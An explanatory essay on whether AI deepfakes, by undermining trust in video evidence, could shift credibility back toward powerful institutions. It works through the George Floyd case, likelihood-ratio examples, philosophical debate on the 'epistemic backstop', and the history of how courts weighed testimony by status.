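# Will Doubt About Recordings Shift Credibility Back to Powerful Institutions?

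## What is the claim, and what does a recording do in a dispute?

George Floyd, a Black man, died in Minneapolis on 25 May 2020 after Derek Chauvin, a white police officer, knelt on his neck for more than nine minutes. Within about a day the public had two accounts of his death, a police statement and a video that a teenager had filmed on her phone, and people believed the video. AI can now fabricate convincing video, so people have a reason to doubt genuine video too. Some philosophers and lawyers worry that if video stops settling disputes like this one, people may go back to believing whoever has the higher standing.

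Axios' *How Minneapolis police initially described George Floyd's murder* (2021) reprints the full text of the Minneapolis Police Department's statement, which was headed "Man Dies After Medical Incident During Police Interaction". The department said that officers answered a report of a forgery, ordered a man out of his car and handcuffed him after he "physically resisted officers". They then noticed that he "appeared to be suffering medical distress" and called an ambulance. The department added that nobody had used a weapon, but did not mention that an officer had knelt on his neck. Anyone with only this statement would have concluded that a man had fallen ill during a routine arrest.

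Darnella Frazier, who was 17, posted her video on Facebook. It showed Chauvin kneeling on the neck of a handcuffed man who pleaded that he could not breathe, and staying there after the man stopped moving. By 26 May the Associated Press was leading with the video, as in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Black man dies in police custody in Minneapolis* (2020). Protests followed around the world, and eleven months later a jury convicted Chauvin of murder. The Pulitzer board gave Frazier a special citation (DW, *Teen who filmed Floyd's death receives Pulitzer honor*, 2021). Even the chief of police, Medaria Arradondo, learned from the video. He testified that a member of the community had asked whether he had seen his officer "choking and killing that man", and that the footage then showed him who was involved and for how long (Washington Examiner, *Minneapolis police chief implies Derek Chauvin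 killed George Floyd*, 2021).

The police statement was partly right and misled mainly by omission. McCarthy (2021), who checked it line by line for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found that officers were responding to a reported forgery and that the shop employee who called them did think Floyd was under the influence of something. John Elder, the police spokesman who wrote the statement, told the Los Angeles Times that he had relied on what sergeants told him and on a log of radio traffic. He had not watched the officers' body-camera footage because that would have meant waiting several hours, and he realised his mistake only when the phone video appeared.

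So the police already held footage of the killing when they issued the statement. Witnesses could also have contradicted it, including a 911 dispatcher who watched the arrest through a surveillance camera, thought at first that her screen had frozen, and reported what she saw to a supervisor. Frazier's video was different because the police did not control it and viewers did not have to trust Frazier to believe it. Floyd's aunt credited the video with ensuring that people knew who was responsible, Poynter reported. She may well have been right, though nobody can know what would have happened without it. The police had already called in state investigators, who might eventually have released the body-camera footage.

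### Some terms

The police statement was testimony, which the philosopher Regina Rini describes as the transmission of knowledge "via say-so" (Rini (2020), in *Deepfakes and the Epistemic Backstop*). The word covers statements by persons or organisations, in or out of court. A fact-finder is whoever has to decide what happened, such as a judge, a jury, a complaints board or, loosely, the public. Status means a speaker's social or official standing, such as rank, office, class, race or profession. Elder had the status of a public office behind him, while Frazier was a schoolgirl.

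"Deepfake" began as the handle of a Reddit user who swapped celebrities' faces into pornography in 2017, and the word soon spread to realistic fakes of all kinds. Here it means a realistic recording, made or altered with AI, that shows something that did not happen. In *Deepfakes*, a survey of the philosophical literature, Cavedon-Taylor uses the word more broadly to include accurate depictions of past or future events, and warns against tying it too closely to deception.

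Two American law professors, Chesney and Citron (2018), introduced the phrase "liar's dividend" in *Deep Fakes*. They noticed that some of the most dangerous lies are denials. As the public learns that video can be faked, a person caught on a genuine video can more plausibly call it a fake. Successful public education about deepfakes therefore increases the liar's dividend, which makes awareness campaigns an awkward solution. Researchers have since run experiments on whether such denials work.

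### The epistemic backstop

Rini argues that people are entitled to believe testimony because speakers have something to lose. A person who tells others that something happened implies that she means it and knows what she is talking about. If she regularly fails to do either, she gets a reputation as a liar or an idiot, and fear of that reputation keeps even people of bad character more or less honest and careful about what they say.

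Recordings, which Rini calls the "epistemic backstop" of this arrangement, strengthen it in two ways. The first is what she calls acute correction, where a recording shows after the event that testimony was false. Her main example is Richard Nixon, who spent months in 1974 denying any part in the cover-up of the Watergate break-in while his aides vouched for him. Nixon had been secretly taping his own office, and a recording he handed over from June 1972 captured him ordering the CIA to interfere with the FBI's inquiry. His closest defenders turned on him, and he resigned within weeks.

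A less famous example of hers is closer to the present question. In 2018 a reporter accused Junichi Fukuda, a senior official in Japan's Finance Ministry, of sexually harassing her during an interview. He denied it. She then released a recording she had made on her phone. Fukuda conceded that the voice perhaps sounded like his, but claimed he could not tell, since he only heard his own voice through his body. The public did not believe him, and he soon resigned. Without the recording, it would have been a reporter's word against a senior official's.

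The other function, which Rini thinks more important, is passive regulation. People who know that a camera or microphone may have caught an event have a reason to describe it carefully. After Donald Trump fired James Comey as head of the FBI in 2017, the two men disagreed about why, and Trump hinted on Twitter that he might have tapes of their conversations. A month later he admitted he had none. Rini writes that many observers took this as a point in Comey's favour, because an FBI director would have known that a tape could turn up and would have chosen his words accordingly.

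There is much better evidence for correction than for regulation. Rini only suspects that false testimony has declined since recording became widespread, and offers cases rather than counts. The Floyd case is some evidence against a strong regulating effect. The police knew that cameras had been running, since their statement mentioned it, but the statement was still badly wrong. Rini also limits the backstop to public events, because most people do not expect anyone to record what they say at home. Someone who reports abuse that happened in private often has no recording for doubt to undermine.

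### Backstop crises

Rini fears a series of "backstop crises", in which a recording emerges that could settle a dispute, everyone recognises that this is what recordings are for, and then someone plausibly claims that the recording is a deepfake. She imagines Nixon insisting that his enemies had synthesised his voice, which would have been absurd in 1974. She then imagines a tape, surfacing late in the 2020 election campaign, on which Trump seems to collude with Russian intelligence. Although she does not admire Trump, she says she would have serious doubts about such a tape, because so many people would have had a motive to fake it.

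Who wins a dispute over a recording does not matter much to Rini's argument, because each controversy gives people a reason to question the next recording. Recordings first lose their power to correct false claims, since a tape that anyone can reasonably challenge no longer settles anything. Their power to regulate what people say fades more slowly. A speaker who once worried that a camera might contradict him can now plan to call the recording a deepfake, and Rini adds that he might even be right.

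People have doctored photographs for about a century, and Photoshop made it widely possible, yet public knowledge has not collapsed. Rini gives several reasons why faked video could do more damage. Video grips people more than stills do, and AI makes it easy to produce fakes in bulk and to order. When Trump's campaign manager Corey Lewandowski denied grabbing a reporter in 2016, the campaign pointed out that no camera had caught it. Journalists then found two videos from different angles, which were persuasive because nobody could have faked two matching videos overnight. Her last reason seems the strongest. "We're falling down one ledge at a time", she said in Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes*. Photographs could lose authority without that collapse because anyone suspicious of a still could ask for the footage.

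Deepfakes were not yet very convincing when Rini wrote, but they are now. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed silent five-second clips of people speaking in public to volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. The volunteers caught 52.6% of the clips made with recent video generators, barely better than guessing, and called 24% of the genuine clips fake. In *Synthetic Realities*, by Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), 87 viewers called 36% of the genuine footage fake, including about half of the real nature scenes. Both studies asked people to look for fakes, so everyday suspicion is probably lower. Still, unlike these viewers, an accused person's supporters have a stake in the answer.

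Software does not yet fill the gap. Most of the nine detectors that Shykula and colleagues tried on the new clips scored near chance, although one improved considerably after they retrained it on newer fakes. Hany Farid, a leading digital forensics expert, says deepfakes now evade tools he built to spot them, according to Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026).

*Measured from the feed* (2026) gives an observable total of about 6.2 billion AI-generated videos a year, most of them from a single service, Grok Imagine, though many presumably deceive no one. In CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* (2026), Farid estimates that half of the widely viewed content on the internet is fake. This is one expert's judgement, but he examines such material for a living. The same report describes a dispute from February 2026, when a Tomahawk cruise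 missile hit an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 150 people. President Trump at first suggested that the missile might have been another country's, and Iran released video as evidence that it was American.

### From a footnote to four links

Some of Rini's critics think people should never have trusted recordings so much and would benefit from a little scepticism. She finds this standard unrealistic, since it would often deprive people of valuable sources of information. She also worries about the transition, because nobody alive has practised the norms people used for weighing testimony before sound recording and film arrived in the nineteenth century.

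Rini raises the claim about powerful institutions in a footnote, where she writes that "we should worry about losing the epistemically equalizing benefits of recordings". She says nineteenth-century habits of belief left marginalised groups especially open to testimonial injustice, the philosopher Miranda Fricker's term for giving speakers less credibility than they deserve because of prejudice. Reliable video has sometimes let such groups confront a public that disbelieved them, she argues, and her example is smartphone videos of police brutality against Black Americans. She credits the point to her research assistant, Daniel Saunders. The paper appeared in August 2020, three months after George Floyd's death.

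Rini says no more than this, and it fits poorly with the main text, where Rini predicts that people will have less reason to trust strangers' testimony in general. If trust in police spokesmen falls as far as trust in bystanders, status brings no new advantage. Chesney and Citron had already made a broader version of the argument in *Deep Fakes*. They warn that if truth becomes a matter of opinion, "power flows to those whose opinions are most prominent", and that this empowers authorities. But prominence doesn't always come with status, and a broadcaster with a huge following and no official position might gain more than a police department.

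To get from doubtful recordings to stronger institutions, then, the argument needs four links, which together make up the credibility shift:

1. Fact-finders give recordings less weight than they used to. This could fail if people go on believing most of what they see, or if courts find workable ways of checking files.

2. Having lost confidence in recordings, they turn to testimony and not to other evidence. They could instead look to phone records, medical findings or a second camera. At Chauvin's trial the jury had an autopsy and several medical experts as well as the video. They could also just believe their own side, which is what Rini expects in political cases.

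3. They weigh that testimony by the speaker's status, as opposed to, say, how detailed it is, or how many independent witnesses agree.

4. The net effect favours powerful institutions over the people who accuse them. This does not follow automatically from the rest, because institutions use recordings too. A police force that can dismiss a bystander's video may also find that jurors dismiss its own.

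The whole chain can be unlikely even if each link is likely. If each of the four links had a 70% chance of holding, given that the ones before it held, the full chain would have only about a 24% chance. These figures are illustrative, and institutions could also gain in another way, for instance if they became the only ones able to produce recordings that people still trust.

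## How much depends on the speaker once a recording is doubted?

A speaker's status can matter a lot or hardly at all, depending on how strong the other evidence is. Simple arithmetic shows how reliable a recording has to be before status stops making a difference, and how little doubt it takes for status to matter again.

The philosopher Don Fallis argues in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry. He takes his definition of information from Brian Skyrms's work on signals. A signal carries the information that something is true if the signal is more likely when that thing is true than when it is false, and the bigger the difference, the more information it carries. A video of a punch used to carry a lot of information, because such a video rarely existed unless someone had thrown a punch. Now that fakes are easy to make,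 the video is more likely to exist even if nobody threw a punch. Genuine videos also carry less information, because viewers can't tell them from fakes.

Fallis compares the effect of fakes on recordings to mimicry among snakes. Coral snakes are venomous, and some harmless king snakes have almost the same colouring. The colouring is a good warning where only coral snakes live and a worse one where king snakes live too, although the coral snakes are just as dangerous. *Real Fakes* (Harris 2022) adds that how much a recording loses as evidence depends on the viewer, since a snake expert is harder to fool, and on the subject. Fakes of politicians cast little doubt on a video of your friends, and a clip of a politician using a slur is more open to doubt than one of the same politician uttering a platitude, even though both are equally easy to fake. Harris also thinks fakes don't have to exist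 to have this effect, and that it is enough if they probably do. By this reasoning, footage of an officer beating someone is especially open to doubt, since it is easy to imagine why somebody might fake it.

Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, shallow epistemic graves*, accept that deepfakes may produce more false positives, meaning convincing videos of things that never happened, but argue that the threat they pose might still be negligible. Whether it is depends partly on what other evidence the fact-finder has.

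### A worked case

The likelihood ratio puts a number on Fallis's difference. It is the probability of a piece of evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio above 1 supports the claim, evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 means the evidence is useless. A fact-finder updates her view by multiplying:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of the first item × ratio of the second item × ...

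Odds are another way of writing probabilities. Odds of 4 to 1 mean 80%, and even odds mean 50%.

Suppose a man leaves an arrest with a bruised face. He complains that the officer punched him, and the officer says the man fell. From the bruise alone, the fact-finder thinks a punch and a fall are equally likely, so the prior odds are 1. She thinks the man is twice as likely to accuse the officer after a punch as after a fall, so the complaint has a ratio of 2. If she gives the officer's word the same weight, his denial has a ratio of 1/2 and the two statements cancel out. If she gives his word more weight because he is an officer, his denial might have a ratio of 1/4.

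Then a video of the punch turns up. If the punch happened, there was perhaps a 50% chance that someone would film it. If it didn't, there was perhaps a 1% chance that a convincing video of it would exist anyway. The video therefore multiplies the odds that the punch happened by 0.50/0.01, or 50. If the officer's word counts for more, the odds are 1 × 2 × 1/4 × 50 = 25, a probability of 96%. If both people's word counts equally, the odds are 50, a probability of 98%. All these figures are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on the exact values.

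| Chance of a convincing video if there was no punch | Likelihood ratio of the video | Probability of a punch if the officer's word counts for more | Probability of a punch if the words count equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50 | 96% | 98% |
| 2% | 25 | 93% | 96% |
| 10% | 5 | 71% | 83% |
| 50% | 1 | 33% | 50% |

The officer's status lowers the probability by 2 percentage points when the video is strong, by 12 when doubt has cut the video's ratio to 5, and by 17 when the video is useless. The fact-finder is equally deferential in every row, because she always gives the officer's denial twice the force it would otherwise have, which halves the odds. Halving the odds lowers a probability near 50% much more than one near 100%.

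The bottom row is an extreme case. In *Deepest Fakes*, Diamantis, Sullivan and Alshanetsky (2026) consider a world where fakes cost nothing and nobody can tell them from genuine recordings by examining the file. They think it would then be rational to distrust nearly all digital media that people bring to court, where litigants have strong motives to fake. But undetectable fakes alone would not push the ratio down to 1. Half of all innocent falls would have to produce a convincing video of a punch for that to happen, and most people who fall during an arrest have no one faking videos for them. The chance of a fake is higher, however, among people who are already lying about a punch, and those are the people a complaints board has to worry about.

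### Where the threshold lies

A change in probability affects the result only if it moves the probability across the standard of proof. Civil courts generally ask whether a claim is more likely than not. With a video ratio of 5, the man in the example meets that test whether or not the fact-finder defers to the officer. The officer's status would decide the case only if the video's ratio were between 1 and 2, which would make the video very weak evidence.

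A criminal trial of the officer is different because guilt must be proved beyond reasonable doubt. Judges usually refuse to put a number on that standard, but suppose it means 95%. With a ratio of 50, the jury convicts whether it gives the two men's words equal weight or favours the officer. With a ratio of 25, it convicts if it gives their words equal weight (96%) but acquits if it favours the officer (93%). The ratio falls from 50 to 25 simply because the chance of a false video rises from 1% to 2%. A change that Atencia-Linares and Artiga could reasonably call negligible would therefore be enough to make status decisive in the most serious cases. This is perhaps the most worrying result of the exercise, though jurors do not reason with this precision and the 95% is a guess.

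Prior beliefs matter as well. Suppose the fact-finder thinks officers rarely punch people and gives the man's account a 20% chance before she hears from anyone. The strong video still raises that to 86% if she favours the officer's word and 93% if she does not. With a ratio of 5, it rises to 38% or 56%, so the officer's status now decides a civil case.

This also means that status can affect the calculation more than once. A fact-finder may start with a favourable view of the police, give extra credit to the officer's denial, and discount the complaint because of who is making it. Even if she starts from equal odds, giving the complaint no weight (so that its ratio falls from 2 to 1) and the denial its ratio of 1/4 leaves the man with a 20% chance without a video. With the strong video, he has a 93% chance. A good recording protects him from all of these biases, even if he doesn't know which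 ones he faces.

### Is the officer's denial worth that much?

So far the video has lost force while the officer's denial has kept its own, which is hard to justify. An innocent officer will nearly always deny wrongdoing, so the value of a denial depends on how often guilty officers admit it. A ratio of 1/4 makes sense only if three-quarters of guilty officers do, and a ratio of 1/2 only if half do. Both shares look too high. A detailed account that fits the other evidence deserves more weight than a bare "I didn't", but because of its detail and not because an officer gave it.

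Guilty officers might admit a punch partly because somebody may have filmed them, which is the regulating effect Rini describes. Suppose that effect fades, and three-quarters of guilty officers now deny the punch, up from a quarter. The denial's ratio rises from 1/4 to 3/4, and without a video the chance that the man's account is true is 60%. A fact-finder who still gave the denial its old weight would put that chance at 33%.

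Complainants also become less afraid that a recording will contradict them. If men who merely fell become more willing to blame the officer, the complaint's ratio might drop from 2 to 4/3. The two statements then cancel out, and the fact-finder is back at 50%. In *Real Fakes*, Harris suggests more generally that people who understand that fakes make lying less risky might view all testimony with more suspicion.

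So a rational fact-finder need not favour the officer when recordings become less convincing. She should trust both men less and rely more on what she already believed. There is some reason to trust the officer more, since he may lose his career if caught lying, while a stranger may lose little. But that threat weakens when recordings are doubted, because they are less likely to expose him.

This result is only slightly better for the complainant than the first calculation. If the fact-finder ends at 50%, the complainant has not shown that his claim is more likely than not, so he loses, and the officer wins without anyone having believed him. Weaker evidence hurts whoever has the burden of proof, which is usually the person accusing an institution. The fact-finder also may not notice that denials have become less reliable, because lies that nobody exposes give her no reason to trust the people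 who tell them any less.

### If doubt falls on one side's footage

The calculation changes again if both sides have recordings. Suppose a friend's video shows the punch, and the police release a body-camera clip in which the officer seems to behave properly. Such a clip might exist even if there was a punch, because it started too late or the camera pointed the wrong way. But say it is ten times as likely if there wasn't, which gives it a ratio of 1/10. If the friend's video has a ratio of 50 and the two men's words cancel out, the odds that there was a punch are 5 to 1, a probability of 83%.

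If doubt about deepfakes weakens both recordings, so that the likelihood ratio for the friend's video falls to 5 and the clip's moves to 1/2, the man's chance drops to 71%. If doubt weakens only the friend's video, his chance drops to 33%. The fact-finder gives the officer's word no special weight in either case. Selective doubt about files does more harm here than deference to the officer's testimony did in the earlier example.

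Doubt could well be selective. By Harris's reasoning about slurs and platitudes, footage of an officer behaving properly would attract less suspicion than footage of a beating, though the police may also have a motive to fake the former. A police force can also document where its files have been, but this may not make its footage more trustworthy. Diamantis and colleagues note that researchers showed in 2018 how to alter police body-camera footage on the device itself. They also point out that someone can use a camera with built-in authentication to film a screen playing a fake.

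### Did people ever trust the recording alone?

The example depends on videos having once had a high ratio whoever made them. Two philosophers doubt that recordings ever worked quite like that.

Joshua Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, rejects Rini's view that watching a video used to be something like seeing the event for oneself. He compares recordings to instruments such as thermometers. People who read a thermometer depend on others to design, make and maintain it properly, even though they aren't trusting any particular person. Likewise, people who believe a recording depend on a community's norms for filming, editing and showing recordings. Deepfakes break those norms, but so do misleading cuts and old clips with new captions. He therefore calls deepfakes a "quantitative downgrade", meaning that they make recordings less reliable but not a different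 kind of evidence.

He supports this with history. After the Paris Commune fell in 1871, the photographer Eugène Appert hired actors to re-enact the revolutionaries' atrocities, pasted the revolutionaries' heads onto the actors' bodies and sold the results as genuine. American newspapers routinely altered photographs. In 1898 an editor of a photography magazine wrote, "Everybody 'fakes'". Things improved without any new way of detecting fakes. By the late 1890s journalists had begun to define themselves as people who report facts, and had turned "fake" from a neutral name for a technique into an insult. News photographers later also came to define themselves this way, and those who manipulated pictures risked their reputations.

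This is a good argument against the idea that video will suddenly become worthless, but a weaker one against the credibility shift, which requires only that video count for less as evidence. In the worked case, status mattered more once the video's ratio fell from 50 to 5, and at the criminal standard, halving the ratio was enough to have this effect. Habgood-Coote also wrote when most deepfakes were "superbly janky", which is no longer true.

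The history may even support the view that doubt shifts credibility back to powerful institutions. Newspapers regained trust because news photographers formed a profession with a reputation to protect. Someone who films an arrest on her phone usually belongs to no such profession, and can't benefit from its reputation unless a newspaper publishes her video. Diamantis and colleagues raise a related problem about courts, where most litigants have never learned a videographer's norms and have a strong incentive to ignore them if nobody can detect a fake. So the remedy that worked a century ago would restore trust mainly in recordings that established organisations make or approve.

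Habgood-Coote recognizes this danger. He complains that much writing about deepfakes is politically conservative, because it aims to shore up established journalism and fact-checkers and neglects what was already wrong with them. He also gives an example of people enforcing norms without an institution. In 2014, Shafiqah Hudson and I'Nasah Crockett started the hashtag #YourSlipIsShowing to expose Twitter accounts whose owners were pretending to be Black. The example is encouraging, but it concerned fake accounts, and it is much harder to establish from a distance whether a punch took place.

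He also suggests, in a footnote, that people may keep testimony honest without recordings by checking different speakers against one another. This could work for the man with the bruised face. If three independent witnesses back him, and each has a ratio of 2, the chance that his account is true is 80% without any video, even when the officer's denial keeps its ratio of 1/4. But there have to be independent witnesses, and the officer may have colleagues who back him too.

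### Does it matter who supplies the video?

Harris (2021) objects more directly in *Video on demand*, arguing that a video's power as evidence has always come partly from its source. People may reject a very realistic video from a dubious source and accept a weak one from a source they trust. He thinks deepfakes are unlikely to change this, and that people who trust the right sources can avoid most of the harm. He gives an example in *Why deepfakes pose less of a threat than many predict*, an essay for a general audience: footage from a reputable news organisation is powerful evidence, while footage from an anonymous social media account is weak evidence however real it looks.

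In the worked case, the same video has a different ratio depending on who supplies it. A fact-finder might think there is a 1% chance that a broadcaster would show a false video of the punch and a 10% chance that the man's friend would post one. The ratio is then 50 for the broadcaster's video and 5 for the friend's. If she also gives the officer's denial extra weight, a complainant with the friend's video reaches 71%. A complainant with the broadcaster's video, before a fact-finder who weighs both men's words equally, reaches 98%. The 27-point difference comes entirely from whom each fact-finder trusts.

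Harris gives a good reason to think that video won't become worthless, but his argument also explains how credibility could shift. When fakes were hard to make, viewers could believe a stranger's video, such as Darnella Frazier's, without knowing much about the stranger. As fakes become easier to make, a video's persuasiveness depends more on who supplies it. People whom fact-finders distrust lose much more from this change than people they already trust.

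Harris could fairly reply that trust is different from status. In his account, testimony is strong evidence when it comes from someone known to be honest and competent, and rank is not the same as honesty or competence. People should be less ready to believe a police department that has issued a misleading statement, and more ready to believe a bystander whose earlier videos checked out. If people judged sources by their records, the third link in the argument would fail, and institutions would gain only the credibility they had earned. But Harris himself warns that people can withhold trust unfairly, place it in the wrong source or exploit it. Most bystanders also film only one event like this in their lives, so they have no record for anyone to check.

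A speaker who lacks credibility can try to borrow someone else's. Harris counts whoever presents a video as its source, so a broadcaster that checks and shows a stranger's footage lends it the broadcaster's credibility. Diamantis and colleagues note that this only moves the problem, since the broadcaster still has to decide whether to believe the stranger. Borrowed credibility helps even less in court, where there are no trusted channels and each side suspects the other.

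Their own answer is to have human testimony support recordings, whereas in Rini's account recordings keep testimony honest. They find their approach empowering because it gives human judgement the deciding role again. The two sides would test each other's evidence and jurors would judge the result, as jurors have long done with witnesses who may be lying. The approach is less empowering for the man with the bruised face, because if jurors have to believe him before they can believe his video, the video can no longer do much for him when they doubt him.

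## How was testimony weighed before recordings existed?

For most of legal history, disputes were like the bruised man's case would have been without his video. Two people gave opposite accounts, and somebody had to choose between them. Courts often chose based on the speakers' status, sometimes under explicit rules. But legislators had abolished many of those rules before recordings became common, so recordings can't be the only reason they ended.

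### Oath-helpers and hot iron

Early medieval courts often avoided choosing between two accounts. The accused could swear that he was innocent and bring other people to swear that his oath was good, a procedure called oath-helping or compurgation. These helpers vouched for the man and didn't need to know the facts. In 585 the Frankish king Guntram questioned whether his dead brother had really fathered Queen Fredegund's son. Three bishops and three hundred leading men swore that he had, and Guntram let the matter drop. *Ordeals, Compurgation, Excommunication and Interdict*, a collection of translated sources, includes the case. Someone with fewer powerful friends would have found it much harder to clear his name.

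In some places the law gave a speaker's rank a fixed weight. Under one Old English text on the customs of Mercia, a nobleman's oath equalled the oaths of six ordinary freemen, so a fact-finder didn't have to estimate how much extra weight his denial deserved.

Accused people who could not clear themselves by oath might have to undergo an ordeal, which left the decision to God. Diamantis and colleagues describe the ordeal of hot iron, in which the accused carried a heated iron weight for nine paces and a priest or judge then had his hand bandaged for three days. If the burn was healing cleanly by then, they judged him innocent, and if it had festered, guilty. In the ordeal of cold water, they tied him up, lowered him in, and judged him innocent if he sank.

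Status affected which ordeal a person faced. The *Anonymous Dooms*, a set of Anglo-Saxon laws, let the accuser choose between iron and boiling water, but by the 1180s freemen faced hot iron and villeins (unfree peasants) faced water, according to the treatise on English law known as Glanvill. It isn't obvious which was easier to survive. Reputation probably mattered more than status. In 1166 Henry II ordered that men who passed the ordeal but whose neighbours thought very badly of them should leave the country anyway. The Ames Foundation, a legal history society at Harvard, describes this ordinance as adding record and reputation to the older forms of proof.

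In 1215 the Church forbade priests to take part in ordeals, which soon died out in England. English judges then let juries decide cases, while lawyers on the Continent built a detailed law of proof.

### Who counted as a witness on the Continent

Continental lawyers combined Roman law with the law of the Church to form what historians call Roman-canon law. Its central rule was that two good witnesses who agreed made a full proof, while a single witness made only half a proof. A judge therefore needed to know who counted as a good witness.

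In about 1216, Tancred of Bologna set out who could testify in a handbook on procedure, which the Ames Foundation's *Glossators* translates in part. He excluded slaves, children under fourteen and "the infamous", meaning people with a legal mark of disgrace. Women could not testify in criminal cases or about wills, and non-Christians could not testify against Christians. Some jurists also wanted to exclude anyone who owned less than fifty gold coins. Tancred objected that this would have excluded the apostles, and he would have barred only those poor people who seemed likely to lie for money. A later treatise in the Ames Foundation's *Commentators* gives the usual reason for doubting the poor, that they are easier to corrupt than the rich. It also repeats a Latin mnemonic verse, also found in Tancred's handbook, that lists what to check in a witness: condition, sex, age, discretion, reputation,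 fortune and faith.

Jurists favoured witnesses of rank and wealth partly out of prejudice, but they also treated rank and wealth as evidence about a person's incentives, much as someone might trust a police officer because he has a career to lose. Justinian, the sixth-century emperor whose legal collections the medieval lawyers studied, had made the same argument after a scandal in the province of Bithynia. A woman had died while making her will, and some of the witnesses had used her dead hand to draw the sign of the cross on the document. Justinian responded by requiring witnesses whose rank, office, wealth or occupation put them above suspicion, or for whom other people could vouch. He also allowed judges to torture obscure witnesses who seemed to be avoiding the truth. These rules fell hardest on humble people, although the scandal hadn't shown that they lied more than others.

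Roman law also gave some protection against powerful people. Judges were to distrust witnesses whom one of the parties could order to testify, and to reject the word of a single witness even if he held high office. Medieval jurists weakened the second rule. Most accepted the statement of a pope, emperor, king or prince as full proof by itself.

Sometimes both sides had witnesses who qualified. In 1205 Pope Innocent III wrote to the bishops of London and Hereford about a dispute between an archdeacon and some monks, who had fewer witnesses. He told the bishops to find for the archdeacon if the witnesses on both sides were equally honest and well regarded, but for the monks if the monks' witnesses were so eminent that their authority outweighed the numbers. Tancred went further and, other things being equal, preferred freeborn witnesses to freed slaves, older witnesses to younger ones, higher-ranking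 witnesses to lower-ranking ones, and men to women. One of his authorities was a Roman rule that was originally about who should look after a will.

Innocent also told the bishops to consider what the witnesses had said and which accounts matched the truth. In a passage of the Digest, the Roman collection from which jurists took many of these rules, judges are told not to rely on a single kind of proof. So status was never the only test. Handbooks are poor evidence of how often judges let it decide a case, but they show that educated lawyers saw nothing wrong with saying openly that a rich man's word was worth more.

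### English law kept many witnesses out

English lawyers avoided conflicts between witnesses differently, by relying where they could on documents, especially sealed ones. By the fourteenth century judges would enforce certain agreements only if the parties had written and sealed them. Sir Geoffrey Gilbert's influential treatise on evidence, published in 1754, ranked documents in detail and covered witnesses in comparatively little detail.

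Sealed documents favoured people who could obtain them, even though nobody had to judge a speaker's honesty, which might seem fairer to people of low status. A monastery or great landowner had clerks to write things down, while a labourer with a spoken promise usually had nothing to show. Similarly, the documented history of a digital file helps only people who can produce it.

English and American judges also barred many people from testifying. Under the competency rules, they excluded the parties to a civil case, the parties' spouses and anyone else with a financial interest in the result. They excluded people with serious criminal convictions and also atheists, on the theory that an oath could not bind someone who did not fear God. Children and criminal defendants could not give sworn evidence either. Gilbert thought that people with something at stake would readily distort the truth,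 so excluding them protected them from perjury and lost little useful evidence.

The results could be absurd. A man who had lent money without a witness or a written record could not testify about the loan or make the borrower testify. His main alternative was an expensive procedure in a separate court, where the borrower answered written questions with a lawyer's help. This was hard on anyone without money, but the rule barred people of every rank, even dukes, from testifying in their own lawsuits.

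When sworn witnesses contradicted each other, judges sometimes told jurors to look for an interpretation of the evidence in which nobody had lied. Treatise writers also advised jurors to lean towards the side with more witnesses. Counting witnesses gives a servant's oath the same weight as his master's, but it favors whoever can bring more of them. A landlord with many tenants could do this more easily than one of the tenants.

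In *The jury's rise as lie detector* (1997), George Fisher argues that English courts depended on the oath for their legitimacy. The public was supposed to believe that God would punish a false oath, so if two sworn witnesses flatly contradicted each other, everyone would see that the oath did not work. Courts therefore arranged criminal trials so that this rarely happened. Until the mid-sixteenth century, only the prosecution could present witnesses. After that, defendants accused of serious crimes could call witnesses too, but those witnesses could not testify under oath until around 1700. Defendants themselves could not testify under oath anywhere in the common-law world until the second half of the nineteenth century.

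This favoured the accuser whatever his rank, because a jury that had to choose between a sworn accusation and an unsworn denial could simply prefer the sworn one. Credibility depended on a person's role in the trial. That arrangement is probably closer to the modern worry about institutions than Tancred's list is, because a court can give extra weight to one side's testimony whatever the speaker's family background.

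In Fisher's account, courts later came to base their legitimacy on the jury instead of the oath. Jurors decide in private and don't give reasons, so nobody can see how they chose between two witnesses or tell whether they chose wrongly. Fisher doubts that jurors deserve the confidence placed in them, since ordinary people do little better than chance at spotting lies. Jurors can also favor the witness of higher rank without telling anyone, and perhaps without noticing, whereas a judge who followed Tancred would have had to state that preference.

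Parliament repealed most of the English competency rules within a few decades. It admitted most interested witnesses and people with convictions in 1843, the parties to civil cases in 1851 and their spouses in 1853. It let atheists testify in 1869 and all criminal defendants in 1898. American states made similar changes over the same period, and in 1864 Maine became the first to let criminal defendants testify generally.

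Fisher and Savarese explain the changes without reference to cameras. Fisher thinks that outside events drove the most important ones, not a principled faith in jurors. The growth of cross-examination also made legislators less afraid of lying witnesses. Savarese, in *Witnesses for the State* (2024), argues that cross-examination cannot fully explain why American courts began to hear more children, and that the child protection movement had much to do with it.

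### A gentleman's word

Status could also decide whom people believed where no legal rule required it. The historian Steven Shapin made the best-known case for this in *A Social History of Truth* (1994), a study of seventeenth-century English science. Robert Boyle and his colleagues in the early Royal Society wanted knowledge based on experiment and observation, but they usually had not seen the experiments and distant places they read about, so they had to decide whose reports to trust.

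Shapin argues that natural philosophers in seventeenth-century England drew on the manners of gentlemen to decide whose testimony to trust. A gentleman had enough money that nobody could easily buy his word, and he had no master who could tell him what to say. He also had his honour to defend, and calling him a liar could lead to a duel. Gentlemen therefore had reason to believe one another and to avoid contradicting one another openly. Servants, tradesmen and women depended on other people, who might control what they said. Paid assistants did much of the work in Boyle's laboratory, yet he seldom named them.

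*Leviathan and the Air-Pump* (1985), an earlier book by Shapin and Simon Schaffer, describes a dispute over the testimony of divers. Boyle held that water presses hard on anything deep inside it, and a critic objected that divers reported not feeling crushed. Boyle replied that the effects of pressure on lifeless objects, which have no opinions, deserved more weight than the reports of "ignorant divers". He was right about water pressure, but his instrument gave a gentleman a way to dismiss humble witnesses. A police force may be able to do the same with a recording that it controls.

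Shapin's critics think he overstates the importance of social rank. Barbara Shapiro, a historian of law and science, argues in *A Culture of Fact* (2000) that English naturalists took their standards for judging reports largely from the law courts. Jurors considered a witness's social standing, but also whether he had been in a position to see the event, whether he had anything to gain, how many others agreed with him and whether his story held together. The naturalists asked similar questions and accepted many reports from sailors and craftsmen.

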